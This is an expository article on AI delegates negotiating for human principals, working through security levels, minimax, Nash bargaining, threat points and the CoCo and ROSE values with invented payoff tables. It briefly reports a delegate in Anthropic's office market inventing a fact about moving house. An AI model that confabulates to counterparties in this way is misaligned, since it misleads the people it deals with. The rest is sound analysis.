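# AI agents that negotiate for principals: payoff floors and the punishment of broken agreements

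## What it means for an AI agent to bargain for someone

Economists have begun to use the term "AI agent" for software that pursues goals in a digital environment on behalf of a human principal. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) define it roughly this way and list negotiation, search and communication among the tasks such software can take over in a market. Computer scientists call this kind of bargaining automated negotiation, and de Jonge's *Introduction to Automated Negotiation* (2025) is a textbook for students new to it.

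Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small working case. For one week in December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, ran a classified market among 69 employees of its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each of them about what they wanted to sell, what they might like to buy and what prices they had in mind. The answers went into the instructions of a separate Claude agent for each person, and these agents then traded with one another on the company's messaging platform. No agent went back to its human for approval before closing a deal. (Anthropic adds that it does not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.)

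Two AI agents agreed on the price of a used bicycle in five messages, none of them written by the people they represented. Rowan had asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. It said it was looking for a bicycle and had up to $100 to spend. The agent of Rowan's colleague Celine offered a folding bike, about ten years old and in need of some care, and suggested $75. Rowan's agent brought up the tyres and the latch and proposed $55. Celine's agent countered with $65, and Rowan's agent accepted.

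Reading the exchange afterwards, Rowan might wonder what kept the price from ending up at $100, since the agent had told the whole market its limit in its opening message. Rowan might also worry that the bike will never turn up. More generally, what is the least a principal can end up with, and what happens if the other side breaks the deal?

A party's payoff floor, the least it can end up with, might mean what it can guarantee itself by its own play (its security level), what the others can hold it down to (its punishment value), or what it has left if the talks collapse. These amounts can differ. A broken agreement matters only as much as its consequences, which depend on who notices, who can respond, and whether responding is worth the trouble.

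### Principals, delegates and payoffs

The *delegate* is the AI agent that negotiates and acts for a person or organisation, the *principal*. "Agent" alone is ambiguous, since economists use it for anyone who acts for somebody else and computer scientists use it for any program that acts. The principal gives the delegate a *mandate*, meaning instructions and limits such as a maximum price. Rowan's mandate came from an interview that lasted less than ten minutes.

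A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a party, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In delegated bargaining, the payoffs that count are the principals'. This is easy to forget because the delegate does all the visible work and a good price looks like success. One participant in Anthropic's market found at the exchange party that his agent had bought him the exact snowboard he already owned, so his payoff was poor even if the price was good.

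*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of large language models (LLMs) bargaining in supply chains, also measures whether agents advance their principals' economic interests, rather than whether they bargain like humans. An agent can create value for both sides together or give value away to its counterparty. It can also destroy value by dragging out the talks or by accepting a deal that leaves its principal worse off than no deal would. All of these except endless delay end in an agreement, so only the principals' payoffs distinguish them.

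How far do the two principals' interests conflict? Take the bicycle again, with invented numbers. Say it is worth $90 to Rowan and $40 to Celine. At a price of $65 each of them gains $25. At $55 Rowan gains $35 and Celine $15. Every price divides the same $50, and if the sale were certain to happen, a dollar more for one would always be a dollar less for the other. Game theorists call such a situation *zero-sum*. (Strictly, the payoffs should add up to zero, but any fixed total creates the same conflict.)

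The sale could still fall through. If the two delegates haggle until one walks away, both principals gain nothing, though both would have preferred any price between $40 and $90. The principals both want a deal but have conflicting interests over its terms, which makes the situation *mixed-motive*, as nearly all bargaining is. Two sides in a strictly zero-sum situation have nothing to negotiate, because no outcome is better for both of them than any other.

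At the opposite end, in *common-interest* situations, the parties rank the outcomes the same way and only have to find the best one together. Anthropic's market came close to this at least once, when one employee's agent offered a free day with her dog and another employee's agent accepted. The agents had no price to negotiate and only had to arrange a date, and the employees went through with the plan.

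### An agreement to share capacity

A simpler example than the bicycle is more useful for studying breach, because much of what might go wrong with the bicycle depends on the people and the office.

Suppose two firms have spare computing capacity at different times of day. Their delegates have agreed that each firm will let the other use its idle machines. Each delegate must then act on the agreement once, without seeing what the other does. Each has three options.

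- *Honour*: make the promised capacity available and use the partner's in return.
- *Cheat*: use the partner's capacity and hold back one's own.
- *Block*: shut the partner out entirely, at some cost to oneself.

The payoffs below are invented. In each cell, the left number goes to the row delegate's principal and the right number to the column delegate's principal.

| | Column Honours | Column Cheats | Column Blocks |
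|---|---|---|---|
| **Row Honours** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, −1 |
| **Row Cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 |
| **Row Blocks** | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | −1, −1 |

If both sides Honour, each principal gets 3. If both Cheat, each gets 1, because a little value survives. A firm that Cheats a partner who Honours gets 5, and the partner gets 0. A firm that Blocks always gets −1. Its partner gets 0 if it Honours or Cheats, because there is nothing left to share or take, and −1 if it also Blocks.

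A *strategy* is a complete plan for how a party will act in every situation it might face. For the bicycle, it would include the first offer, a reply to every possible counter-offer, and the point at which to walk away. When the parties each move once, at the same time, a strategy is a choice of Honour, Cheat or Block. A party can also use a *mixed strategy*, which assigns a probability to each move and is valued by the average payoff it produces. A delegate that flips a fair coin between Honour and Cheat gets 4 on average against a partner who Honours (half of 3 plus half of 5), and 0.5 against a partner who Cheats.

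What should one expect two competent delegates to do? The usual starting point is the *Nash equilibrium*, after the mathematician John Nash: a combination of strategies in which no party could do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Write u₁(s₁, s₂) for the first party's payoff when it plays s₁ and the other plays s₂. The pair (s₁\*, s₂\*) is a Nash equilibrium if

u₁(s₁\*, s₂\*) ≥ u₁(s₁, s₂\*) for every strategy s₁ the first party could choose,

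and the matching condition holds for the second party. The definition requires nothing about the outcome being good, or fair, or what the parties said they would do.

Honour/Honour is not an equilibrium, because a delegate that expects its partner to Honour can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by Cheating. The only equilibrium of a single round is Cheat/Cheat.

Block yields −1 whatever the partner does, while Cheat yields 5, 1 or 0. A delegate that maximizes its principal's average payoff will therefore never play Block, even with a small probability, because moving that probability to Cheat always raises the average.

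That leaves Honour and Cheat. Suppose the partner Honours with probability p and Cheats with probability 1 − p. Then Honour earns 3p on average, and Cheat earns 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p. Cheat earns 1 + p more, which is positive for every p, so it is the better choice whatever the partner does. The table is symmetric, so the same reasoning applies to the column player. Both delegates therefore Cheat, and there is no equilibrium in which either mixes the two moves.

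(There is one tie in the table. Against a partner who Blocks, Honour and Cheat both yield 0. It does not rescue Honour here, because the first step has already ruled out a partner who Blocks.)

The four cells in the upper left are the standard prisoner's dilemma, which leaves out Block. In a single round, Block harms the party that uses it and gains it nothing. But partners in real life can often do something worse to each other than cheat, and a move that hurts both sides may still be useful as a threat, though whether the threat is credible is a separate question.

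An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if no other outcome would make one party better off without making another worse off. Cheat/Cheat is not efficient, because Honour/Honour would raise both payoffs from 1 to 3. Honour/Honour is efficient. So are the two outcomes in which one firm gets 5 and the other gets 0, because any other outcome would lower the payoff of the firm that gets 5. An efficient outcome need not be fair, and a principal who hears only that a delegate "reached an efficient outcome" can't tell whether the principal's own payoff was 5, 3 or 0.

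### Proposals, promises and binding agreements

The two delegates had already agreed to share. Why did that not help?

It depends on what kind of agreement they had. A *proposal* offers terms and commits nobody until the other side accepts, like the cowboy's offer of $55. A *promise* states what a party will do but leaves it free to do something else. "$65 it is!" was a promise, judging by the words alone. A *binding agreement* may use the same words as a promise, but something beyond the parties' word either prevents them from breaking it or penalizes breaking it enough to make that the worse choice.

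In the capacity example, a promise doesn't change any of the nine cells of the table. Even if both delegates say "we will Honour" and believe each other, either can still get 5 instead of 3 by Cheating. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk. Cheap talk can be very useful when interests coincide, as with the day with the dog, because then nobody gains by saying one thing and doing another.

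A binding agreement changes the payoff table. If it removes Cheat and Block for both sides, only Honour/Honour remains. If it makes a firm that Cheats pay a large enough penalty, Honour becomes the better choice even though every option is still available. The agreement must bind both firms. If only one is bound to Honour, the other will Cheat and get 5, and the bound firm will get 0, less than it would get if both cheated.

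Given the payoffs in the table, a delegate that keeps its word against a partner who Cheats leaves its own principal with nothing. A principal who counts on promises alone therefore depends on how somebody else built and instructed the other delegate. People keep plenty of promises that nobody enforces, and some delegates may well do the same because language models are trained on what people write. Experiments can test whether they do.

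Real deals often enforce some terms and leave others to promises. In Anthropic's market, the company handled payment after the experiment by giving each participant a $100 gift card, plus or minus whatever their agent had earned or spent, so a buyer could not take the goods and refuse to pay. Delivery depended on participants bringing the goods to the office, though they had a social reason to do so because they would see their colleagues again the following week.

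*A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), by the IT services company Cognizant, separates the stages more sharply. It describes Cognizant's demonstration, in which a customer's agents can ask travel companies' agents about prices, but the answers are not binding. To transact, the customer's side sets a mandate, including a private spending limit, that nobody can change later. Each seller submits a sealed bid, and the arbiter, an ordinary program with fixed rules, either issues a binding offer or reports that no agreement is possible. In Cognizant's example, the customer wants a Christmas trip to Santa Cruz for at most $1,000. The arbiter returns three offers, and the system puts a hold on the money only after the customer approves one. This is a vendor's account of its own demo, so it isn't evidence that the scheme would work in real commerce, but it does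 show that a designer can choose when negotiation becomes binding.

### What changes when the delegate is software

People have long worried about what their brokers, lawyers and ambassadors would agree to when unsupervised, and software gives them new ways to control a delegate. A principal can copy a software delegate. Anthropic ran four versions of its market at the same time, with an agent for every participant in each, and in a sequel about trading books, *Project Swap* (2026), it re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* points out that automation can extend bargaining to suppliers a firm could not otherwise negotiate with individually, but that systematic errors then scale along with the gains. A principal can also end a delegate. A broker who breaks his word still needs work next year, but a program that does so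 may no longer exist by the end of the day, so any punishment has to reach the principal to have an effect. A principal can let the other side inspect the delegate's code and instructions, which is impossible with a human's intentions, although reading a language model's instructions does not settle what it will do. And a principal can use code to make some moves impossible, as Cognizant does by not letting the seller's language model choose the numbers in a bid. Some of these powers are needed because software delegates have weaknesses of their own. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that agents can work for longer than people and take in large bodies of information at once, but are prone to confabulation, the confident invention of facts. In the talks about the dog, for example, one delegate apologised for a slow reply and explained that it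 had been busy moving into its new place. The paper also notes that existing institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough.

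## The least an agent can secure by its own play

Suppose a principal in the capacity example tells its delegate to assume the worst about the partner. The delegate can find the lowest payoff in each row of the table. Honour can yield 3, but it yields 0 if the partner Cheats or Blocks. Cheat yields 0 if the partner Blocks. Block yields −1 whatever the partner does. The best of these worst cases is 0, so the delegate can guarantee its principal 0 without trusting the partner.

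Game theorists call this amount the *security level*, or maximin value. Write s₁ for the first party's strategy and s₋₁ for the strategies of everybody else. Then

security level = max over s₁ of [ min over s₋₁ of u₁(s₁, s₋₁) ].

The inner part is the worst that can happen to a given strategy, and the outer part picks the strategy whose worst case is best. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Introduction to Noncooperative Game Theory*, suggest imagining that the first party commits to a strategy, and that the others learn what it is and then choose whatever hurts the first party most. Real counterparties are seldom that spiteful, but a party that plays its security strategy gets at least its security level on average, whatever the others do and for whatever reason.

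The *punishment value*, or minmax value, reverses the order:

punishment value = min over s₋₁ of [ max over s₁ of u₁(s₁, s₋₁) ].

For the punishment value, the others commit first, and the party responds as well as it can, knowing their strategies. In the capacity example, a delegate can get 5 from a partner committed to Honour, 1 from one committed to Cheat and 0 from one committed to Block. The partner does the most damage by committing to Block, so the punishment value is 0. Mixing Block with another strategy would only help the delegate, who never gets less than 0 by playing Cheat.

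Both numbers are 0 here. In general, the punishment value can't be lower than the security level, because a party that knows what the others will do can still play its security strategy. It can be higher, as a children's game shows.

### Matching pennies and the minimax theorem

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If the first player must commit to a side and the second knows which, the second picks the other side and the first gets −1. If the second must commit and the first knows which side, the first picks the same side and gets +1. With pure strategies only (no randomising), the first player's security level is therefore −1 and its punishment value is +1.

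If the first player shows heads with probability p, its average payoff is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 against heads and 1 − 2p against tails. When one of these is positive the other is negative, so the first player maximises its worst-case payoff at p = ½, where both are 0. The second player can also hold the first to an average of 0 by randomising evenly. The security level has risen from −1 and the punishment value has fallen from +1, so both are now 0.

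Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the theory of parlour games"), proved that this always happens when two players with finitely many moves are in a zero-sum situation and may randomise. This is the *minimax theorem*:

max over s₁ of [ min over s₂ of u₁(s₁, s₂) ] = min over s₂ of [ max over s₁ of u₁(s₁, s₂) ].

The equality holds in every finite two-player game, not just zero-sum ones. This matters for delegates because they mostly bargain in mixed-motive situations. Neither side of the equation contains the second player's payoffs, so replacing them with the negatives of the first player's leaves the first player's two values unchanged. The resulting game is zero-sum, so the theorem applies to it, and the two values are equal in the original game too. UBC's *Assignment #3* (2023), a problem sheet for a game theory course, sets this result as an exercise.

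The theorem also implies that every Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game pays each player exactly its security level, as Shoham and Leyton-Brown show. This result does not carry over to the capacity example, which has a security level of 0 and an equilibrium payoff of 1.

### Computing a security strategy

With two or three moves a person can find the security strategy by hand. For larger tables the lecture notes *Non-Cooperative Games* give a *linear program*, a type of optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear and which standard software solves efficiently. Let xᵢ be the probability of the party's own move i, and pᵢⱼ its payoff when it plays i and the other side plays j. Then:

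maximise v

subject to x₁p₁ⱼ + x₂p₂ⱼ + … + xₘpₘⱼ ≥ v for every move j of the other side,

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₘ = 1, and every xᵢ ≥ 0.

The number v is a lower bound on the agent's average payoff, and the solver finds the largest v that the constraints allow. Only the other side's pure moves need to be checked, because a mixture of moves produces an average of their payoffs, and an average can't be lower than its lowest component.

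For the capacity example, with probabilities h, c and b for Honour, Cheat and Block, the constraints are:

- against Honour, 3h + 5c − b ≥ v
- against Cheat, c − b ≥ v
- against Block, −b ≥ v

The last line limits v to at most 0, and v reaches 0 when b = 0. Every mixture of Honour and Cheat satisfies the other two lines, so every such mixture is a security strategy, including always playing Honour. Cheat gives a higher payoff than Honour against a partner who Honours or Cheats, but the program does not favour it because it maximizes only the worst-case payoff.

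In other games the security strategy has to be random. Suppose two delegates each pick a data centre for a joint project. The first principal gets 2 if both pick site A, 1 if both pick site B and 0 if they differ. Shoham and Leyton-Brown use the same payoffs in a game called Battle of the Sexes. If the first principal's delegate always picks the same site, it guarantees only 0. If it picks A with probability a, the expected payoff v that it can guarantee must satisfy 2a ≥ v and 1 − a ≥ v. The largest such v is 2/3, at a = 1/3.

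This 2/3 is an average. Against a partner who always goes to A, the delegate gets a payoff of 2 one time in three and nothing otherwise. A principal who makes this deal only once and needs to come away with something can't rely on 2/3 as a floor.

Every linear program has a dual. Here the dual is the opponent's problem of finding a mixture that puts the lowest possible ceiling on what the first party can earn. Strong duality, a general result about linear programs, makes the highest floor equal to the lowest ceiling, and the lecture notes prove von Neumann's theorem this way.

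The program uses only the party's own payoffs, so a delegate can compute its security level without knowing what the counterparty wants. This helps in bargaining, where counterparties have good reasons to hide their preferences.

### Several opponents and one coin

With three or more parties, the two values can differ again, even when everyone randomises. Suppose a firm must run a job worth 1 in either a morning or an evening slot. Two rivals can each flood one slot with requests, and the job fails only if both flood the slot the firm has chosen. This example relabels a three-player matching pennies game that Farina (2021) uses in *Correlated strategies and team coordination* to show where the minimax theorem fails.

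The firm can secure a payoff of ½ by flipping a fair coin to choose its slot. Rivals who know this can both flood the morning slot, but they will hit the firm's job only half the time.

The punishment value is calculated with the rivals committing first and the firm responding. If each rival flips its own coin, both choose the morning with probability ¼ and both choose the evening with probability ¼. Otherwise they choose different slots and do no harm. Whichever slot the firm picks, its job survives with probability ¾. The rivals can't do better with other probabilities. If they choose the morning with probabilities q and r, the firm picks the slot where a joint attack is less likely. The probability of an attack there is the smaller of qr and (1 − q)(1 − r), which is never more than ¼. The firm's punishment value is therefore ¾, while its security level is only ½.

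The rivals do worse with separate coins because the coins sometimes land differently. A single opponent controlling both rivals could send them both to attack in the morning half the time and in the evening the other half, which would hold the firm to ½. Two rivals who share one coin can do the same, and then the values are equal again. Farina points out that they can do this without talking before the game, for example by using a common clock to seed the same random number generator. Software delegates could do this easily. A principal that faces several of them should count on only ½, not the extra ¼ it gets when they randomize separately.

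The security level is also easier to compute. Hansen, Hansen and colleagues note in *Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values* that finding it with many players reduces to the two-player problem, so the same kind of linear program works. The punishment value is much harder to compute when the punishers randomise separately, which matters for repeated dealings.

### Other amounts that look like floors

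A principal might take any of three numbers in the capacity example for a minimum. The delegate can secure only 0 by its own play, whatever the partner does. It gets 1 in the single-round equilibrium, but only if the partner acts in its own interest and so does not Block. It gets 3 if both sides keep the agreement, which in a single round requires the partner to pass up a gain.

A party's *reservation value* is the worst deal it would still prefer to no deal, and it depends on the party's alternatives. The bicycle was worth $90 to Rowan. If no other bicycle is for sale, Rowan's delegate should accept any price below $90. If someone else offers an equally good one for $70, the delegate should not pay Celine more than $70, even though her bicycle is still worth $90 to Rowan.

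Suppose one of the two firms could rent machines from a cloud provider instead of sharing, for a payoff of 2. Its reservation value in the talks is then 2. A sharing agreement is worth 3 if both sides keep it and 1 if both Cheat, so whether the firm should sign depends on how far it trusts the partner. Once it has signed and given up the rental, it must choose between Honour, Cheat and Block, and it can again secure only 0. If it could still drop out at the last moment and rent, the table would need a fourth row with 2 in every column, and the security level would rise to 2. (What both sides receive when talks fail, and how threats change it, is a separate problem.)

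A contract can also set a minimum. The two firms might agree that a partner who Cheats or Blocks must pay enough compensation to bring the other's payoff up to 2.5. That is more than the firm can secure alone, but the agreement needs an enforcer, such as a court or a company that controls the payments, as Anthropic did in its office market. If the enforcer acts only half the time and the firm otherwise gets 0, the firm receives 1.25 on average.

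### What the guarantee takes for granted

The security level is a mathematical guarantee about a table of payoffs, so a principal benefits from it only if the table describes the real situation.

The payoff table must correctly reflect what each player knows. The firm with the morning and evening slots can secure ½ by flipping a coin because its rivals may know about the coin flip but can't see the result. If the booking system displays the chosen slot, or if the rivals can predict the delegate's random numbers, both rivals can choose the same slot and leave the firm with 0. A delegate whose code the other side can read therefore needs a source of randomness that the other side can't reproduce.

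The security level has to be calculated from the principal's real payoffs, which a delegate may know only roughly. Andersen and Conitzer (2013), in *Fast Equilibrium Computation for Infinitely Repeated Games*, remark that nobody could specify all the payoffs in "the exceptionally complex game of real life". Suppose the firm turns away customers to keep its promised machines free, and can't serve them later unless the partner's machines arrive. Honouring a partner who Cheats then yields −2 rather than the 0 in the table. The true security level is still 0, because Cheat still guarantees it. But the linear program gave Honour the same floor as Cheat, and a delegate that chose Honour has a real floor of −2 at best.

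Errors in the payoff table do limited damage. If no payoff in the table is off by more than e, the computed strategy still guarantees at least the computed floor minus e, because an average of payoffs can't be off by more than the largest error in any one of them.

A missing action on the partner's side is more dangerous, because nothing in the table limits how bad it can be. Suppose the partner has a fourth option, copying the firm's customer data over the shared connection. The firm then gets −4 if it Honours or Cheats, since both leave the connection open. Block closes the connection and still gives the firm −1. Adding this column makes Block the security strategy and lowers the security level from 0 to −1. A delegate whose table lacks the column keeps playing Honour or Cheat and can end up with −4, even though it solved its linear program correctly. Moves missing from the delegate's own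 list can only make its estimate of the security level too low, as the last-minute rental did, so the search for gaps in the table should begin with what the other side could do.

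## Fallbacks and threats when talks fail

If two delegates fail to agree, their principals still end up with something. Rowan buys a bicycle elsewhere, and a firm without a sharing partner rents machines. The parties' payoffs when negotiation fails are called the *disagreement point*. Unlike a security level, which assumes the counterparty does its worst, the disagreement point depends on what the counterparty actually does after talks fail, which may be much milder.

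In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked how much each of two bargainers should expect to gain from a deal. He studied a simple case in which neither can affect the other without consent, so neither can change the disagreement point, which is what each gets if talks fail. He also assumed that both are highly rational, know each other's preferences and bargain equally well.

Write d₁ and d₂ for the two disagreement payoffs. Nash's solution is the deal that gives neither party less than its disagreement payoff and maximises the product of the gains:

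(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

He derived this from four conditions:

- No other available deal is better for both parties.
- If the parties would choose a certain deal from a large set of options, they still choose it when some of the other options disappear.
- If the situation looks the same from both sides, both gain the same.
- The units in which a party's payoffs are expressed make no difference.

The proof starts by choosing units so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the deal with the largest product of payoffs gives each party 1. No available deal can then have payoffs that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that usually picked (1, 1) and occasionally picked that deal would have a product above 1, the largest possible product. All the available deals therefore fit inside a square that is symmetric between the parties and has (1, 1) in the middle of its outer edge. If every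 point in the square were available, the parties would choose (1, 1) by the first and third conditions. By the second condition, they still choose (1, 1) when only the real deals are available.

In Nash's example, two people, Bill and Jack, swap belongings without money. In the solution, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. On Nash's figures, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack would gain 4. The total would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56. If they could also pay each other, and a unit of gain were worth a dollar to both, Bill would keep the ball and pay Jack $5, so that each gained 9.

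Economists call payoffs *transferable* when the parties can move them one for one like this. Let M be the largest total that the two parties can produce together. Nash's solution then gives both the same gain over their fallbacks:

u₁ = (M + d₁ − d₂) / 2 and u₂ = (M + d₂ − d₁) / 2.

In the bicycle example, with $50 to share and nothing to fall back on, the price is $65. If Rowan can buy the other bicycle for $70, Rowan's fallback is a gain of $20. That leaves $30 to share, and the price drops to $55.

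### Making the fallback worse

Suppose two principals have 10 to divide, and each gets 2 if the talks fail. An agreement adds 6, which they split equally, so each ends up with 5.

Now suppose the first delegate commits to filing a lawsuit if there is no agreement. The suit would cost its own principal 1 and the other principal 2, so the fallbacks move from 2 and 2 to 1 and 0. An agreement now adds 9, which the two sides share equally, so the split becomes 5.5 and 4.5. They reach an agreement and the suit is never filed, so the first principal gains 0.5 from the threat without bearing the cost of carrying it out.

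In general, a threat that would lower its maker's fallback by c and its target's by h changes d₁ − d₂ by h − c and, by the formula above, the maker's payoff by (h − c)/2. A threat therefore benefits its maker when it would hurt the target more than the maker. If both delegates in the example commit to lawsuits, and the damage adds up, the fallbacks are −1 and −1 and the split returns to 5 and 5. Neither principal gains, and both lose more if the talks break down.

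Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to situations with threats. In this model, each party first commits to what it will do if they don't agree. The two threats together determine the disagreement point, and the parties then bargain from there as in the 1950 theory. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, point out that the choice of threats is itself a game, and that all its equilibria give the same payoffs. (In an earlier version for the RAND Corporation, Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, reached the solution by two routes, from axioms and from a model of the negotiation itself.)

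A disagreement point that results from threats is often called a *threat point*. In work on repeated games, the same term often means the list of all the parties' punishment values, which can differ from the disagreement point. In the lawsuit example, when only the first party can sue, it can hold the second to 0, but the second can't push the first below 2, so the punishment values are (2, 0). Failed talks can't produce these two payoffs together, because the first party can't file the suit and keep its 2. Someone who mistakenly used (2, 0) as the disagreement point would expect a split of 6 and 4 instead of 5.5 and 4.5.

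### The cooperative-competitive value

With transferable payoffs, the first party's share rises with d₁ − d₂. It chooses its threat to make this difference as large as possible, and the second party chooses its own to make it as small as possible. The choice of threats is therefore zero-sum, even though the parties have a common interest in reaching a deal. By von Neumann's minimax theorem the difference has a single value, D, and the final payoffs are

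(M + D) / 2 for the first party and (M − D) / 2 for the second.

Kalai and Kalai call this the *cooperative-competitive value*, or CoCo value. They illustrate it with two hot-dog vendors, who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second $1. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally.

| | Second at airport | Second at beach |
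|---|---|---|
| **First at airport** | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| **First at beach** | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Without an agreement, both vendors go to the beach, where the first earns $300 and the second $100. They also both choose the beach when each tries only to maximise its lead over the other, which gives the first vendor a lead of $200. Their largest possible total is $680, with the first vendor at the beach and the second at the airport. The CoCo value is therefore (680 + 200)/2 = $440 for the first vendor and (680 - 200)/2 = $240 for the second. To reach it, the first vendor takes the beach and pays the second $160. If side payments were impossible, they would flip a coin for the beach under Nash's 1950 solution with the same fallback, and would earn $420 and $140 on average.

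The formula also shows that Block is not a useful threat in the capacity example if the two firms can pay each other. Suppose both firms will Cheat if their talks fail, so that each gets 1. A firm that committed to Block instead would reduce its own fallback payoff by 2 and its partner's by only 1, so its share of the deal would fall from 3 to 2.5.

In a longer paper, *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) show that several older solutions with threats, including Nash's, all give this value when payoffs are transferable. They also prove that only this value satisfies a short list of axioms. One of these, monotonicity in actions, requires that having more options never leaves a party worse off. The value assumes binding agreements, side payments and parties who care only about average payoffs. A delegate can compute it by applying the linear program for security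 strategies to the differences in payoffs, but it needs to know both principals' payoffs.

With three or more parties, groups can make threats too. Kohlberg and Neyman, in *Cooperative strategic games*, define a value for any number of parties that takes such threats into account and agrees with the Kalais' value for two. Ray and Vohra (2024) instead treat a group's threat as a constraint on the deal, which has an effect only if the group could get more by carrying out the threat than it would get anyway. Suppose three firms have 12 to divide and get nothing if they all disagree, but two of them could earn 5 together without the third. An equal split already gives the pair 8, so their threat to leave changes nothing. If they could earn 9 together, the deal would have to give them 9 and leave the third firm with 3.

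### The incentive to build threats

Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, objects in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that the CoCo value gives everyone a reason to invent worse and worse ways of hurting each other. Suppose one party becomes able to take an action that it doesn't care about but that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid. By the rule above, with c = 0 and h = 1,000, the first party can demand $500 not to take it.

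The party that makes such a threat usually does not want to carry it out. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a reprint of a 1959 lecture, Ellsberg (1968) notes that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out is costly or irrational. In the lawsuit example, the first principal would have 2 without the suit and 1 with it, so once the talks have failed it would rather not sue. It gains 0.5 only because its delegate committed in advance to suing. If both sides know that the commitment works only half the time, the fallbacks average 1.5 and 1, and the gain shrinks to 0.25.

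Diffractor traces the problem to monotonicity in actions. If failure to agree led automatically and unavoidably to a lawsuit, both sides might reasonably accept payoffs of 5.5 and 4.5. If the first party then gains the option not to sue, monotonicity requires that it still get at least 5.5, even though suing is now its own choice. Diffractor would make concessions to someone who can't avoid doing harm, but not to someone who can. His other example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent swerves. If the car gets a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that this driver swerve some of the time.

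Kalai and Kalai defend the axiom by arguing that an arbiter should reward parties for revealing more options, because revealing them raises the total that everyone can share. This is persuasive for options that create value, but the axiom also applies to options that create none, such as a new way to sue.

The incentive does damage when preparing a threat uses up resources. Suppose each delegate in the lawsuit example can prepare a suit at a cost of 0.2, paid whether or not the talks succeed. If only one delegate prepares, its principal gets 5.3 and the other gets 4.5. If both prepare, each principal gets 4.8, less than the 5 each would get if neither did. Both delegates still prepare, because doing so is better for their own principal whatever the other side does.

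Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, study this kind of waste in a model where two parties contest a piece of land. Each party first divides its labour between making guns and producing goods. Guns improve its chance of winning a fight, but both sides prefer to divide the land rather than fight over all of it. They then divide it by a rule that they both knew when they chose their guns. The paper compares three rules:

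- *Split the surplus* gives both parties the same gain over what they would get by fighting.
- *Equal sacrifice* makes both fall equally short of their ideal payoff, which is the most a party could get while leaving the other no worse off than in a fight.
- The *Kalai–Smorodinsky* rule gives both the same fraction of the largest gain they could hope for.

When the parties are identical, they build the most guns under split the surplus, fewer under Kalai–Smorodinsky and the fewest under equal sacrifice. Each gets half the land in every case, so the extra guns are wasted, and payoffs are highest under equal sacrifice and lowest under split the surplus. Under split the surplus, a gun directly improves its owner's claim. Under equal sacrifice, it helps only by lowering the other side's ideal payoff, and it also lowers the owner's ideal payoff because guns use up labour. The ranking can fail when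 the parties are very different, although in the paper's simulations neither of the other two rules made both sides better off than equal sacrifice did. Nash's solution was too hard to compare analytically, but in simulations it behaved most like Kalai–Smorodinsky.

This result holds only if payoffs can't be transferred between the parties. If they can settle in money, each party's ideal payoff is M minus the other's fallback, and all three rules give the first party (M + d₁ − d₂)/2. Two delegates bargaining over a price would then have the same reason to prepare threats under any of the three. To remove that reason, the principals would have to change what counts as the fallback or stop measuring gains from it.

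### Fallbacks that are equilibria

Diffractor's first proposal is to accept a fallback only if each side's action is the best response to the other's. In the lawsuit example, this rules out the suit, because after talks fail the first party would get 1 by suing and 2 by not suing. The fallbacks stay at 2 and 2, and the split stays at 5 and 5. Nothing changes for the hot-dog vendors, because both would go to the beach anyway.

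He suggests using *correlated equilibria*. In a correlated equilibrium, each party gets a recommended move from a shared random signal, and no party can gain by ignoring its recommendation as long as the others follow theirs. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the parties' moves are independent. Correlated equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, and any mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium.

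But a game can have many equilibria. Suppose that, in the example of the two delegates who each choose a data centre, the second principal's payoffs mirror the first's. The principals then get 2 and 1 if both delegates choose site A, and 1 and 2 if both choose site B. Both outcomes are equilibria, and neither leaves anything to gain from a deal, so the first principal gets 2 if the fallback is site A and 1 if it is site B. The delegates now disagree about the fallback instead of the deal. Diffractor acknowledges this problem and a second one. With more than two parties, what a group can earn depends on whether the outsiders cooperate with each other, and the theory doesn't specify which to assume.

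### The ROSE value

In a later proposal, Diffractor replaces the fallback with a procedure for making offers. He calls the result the ROSE value, for random-order surplus extraction. With two parties and transferable payoffs, the procedure works as follows.

1. A coin flip decides who moves first.
2. The first mover commits to a strategy and expects the other to respond in its own interest. It pays the other just enough to choose the response with the highest total instead, and claims the rest.
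3. The second mover guarantees the first mover this amount in return for its part in the best outcome overall, and keeps whatever is left.
4. Each party's value is the average over the two orders.

The most that the first party can extract by moving first is

E₁ = max over s₁ of [ max over s₂ of (u₁ + u₂) − max over s₂ of u₂ ],

where u₁ and u₂ depend on both strategies. With E₂ defined in the same way for the second party, the first party's ROSE value is (M + E₁ − E₂)/2, and the second party gets the rest of M.

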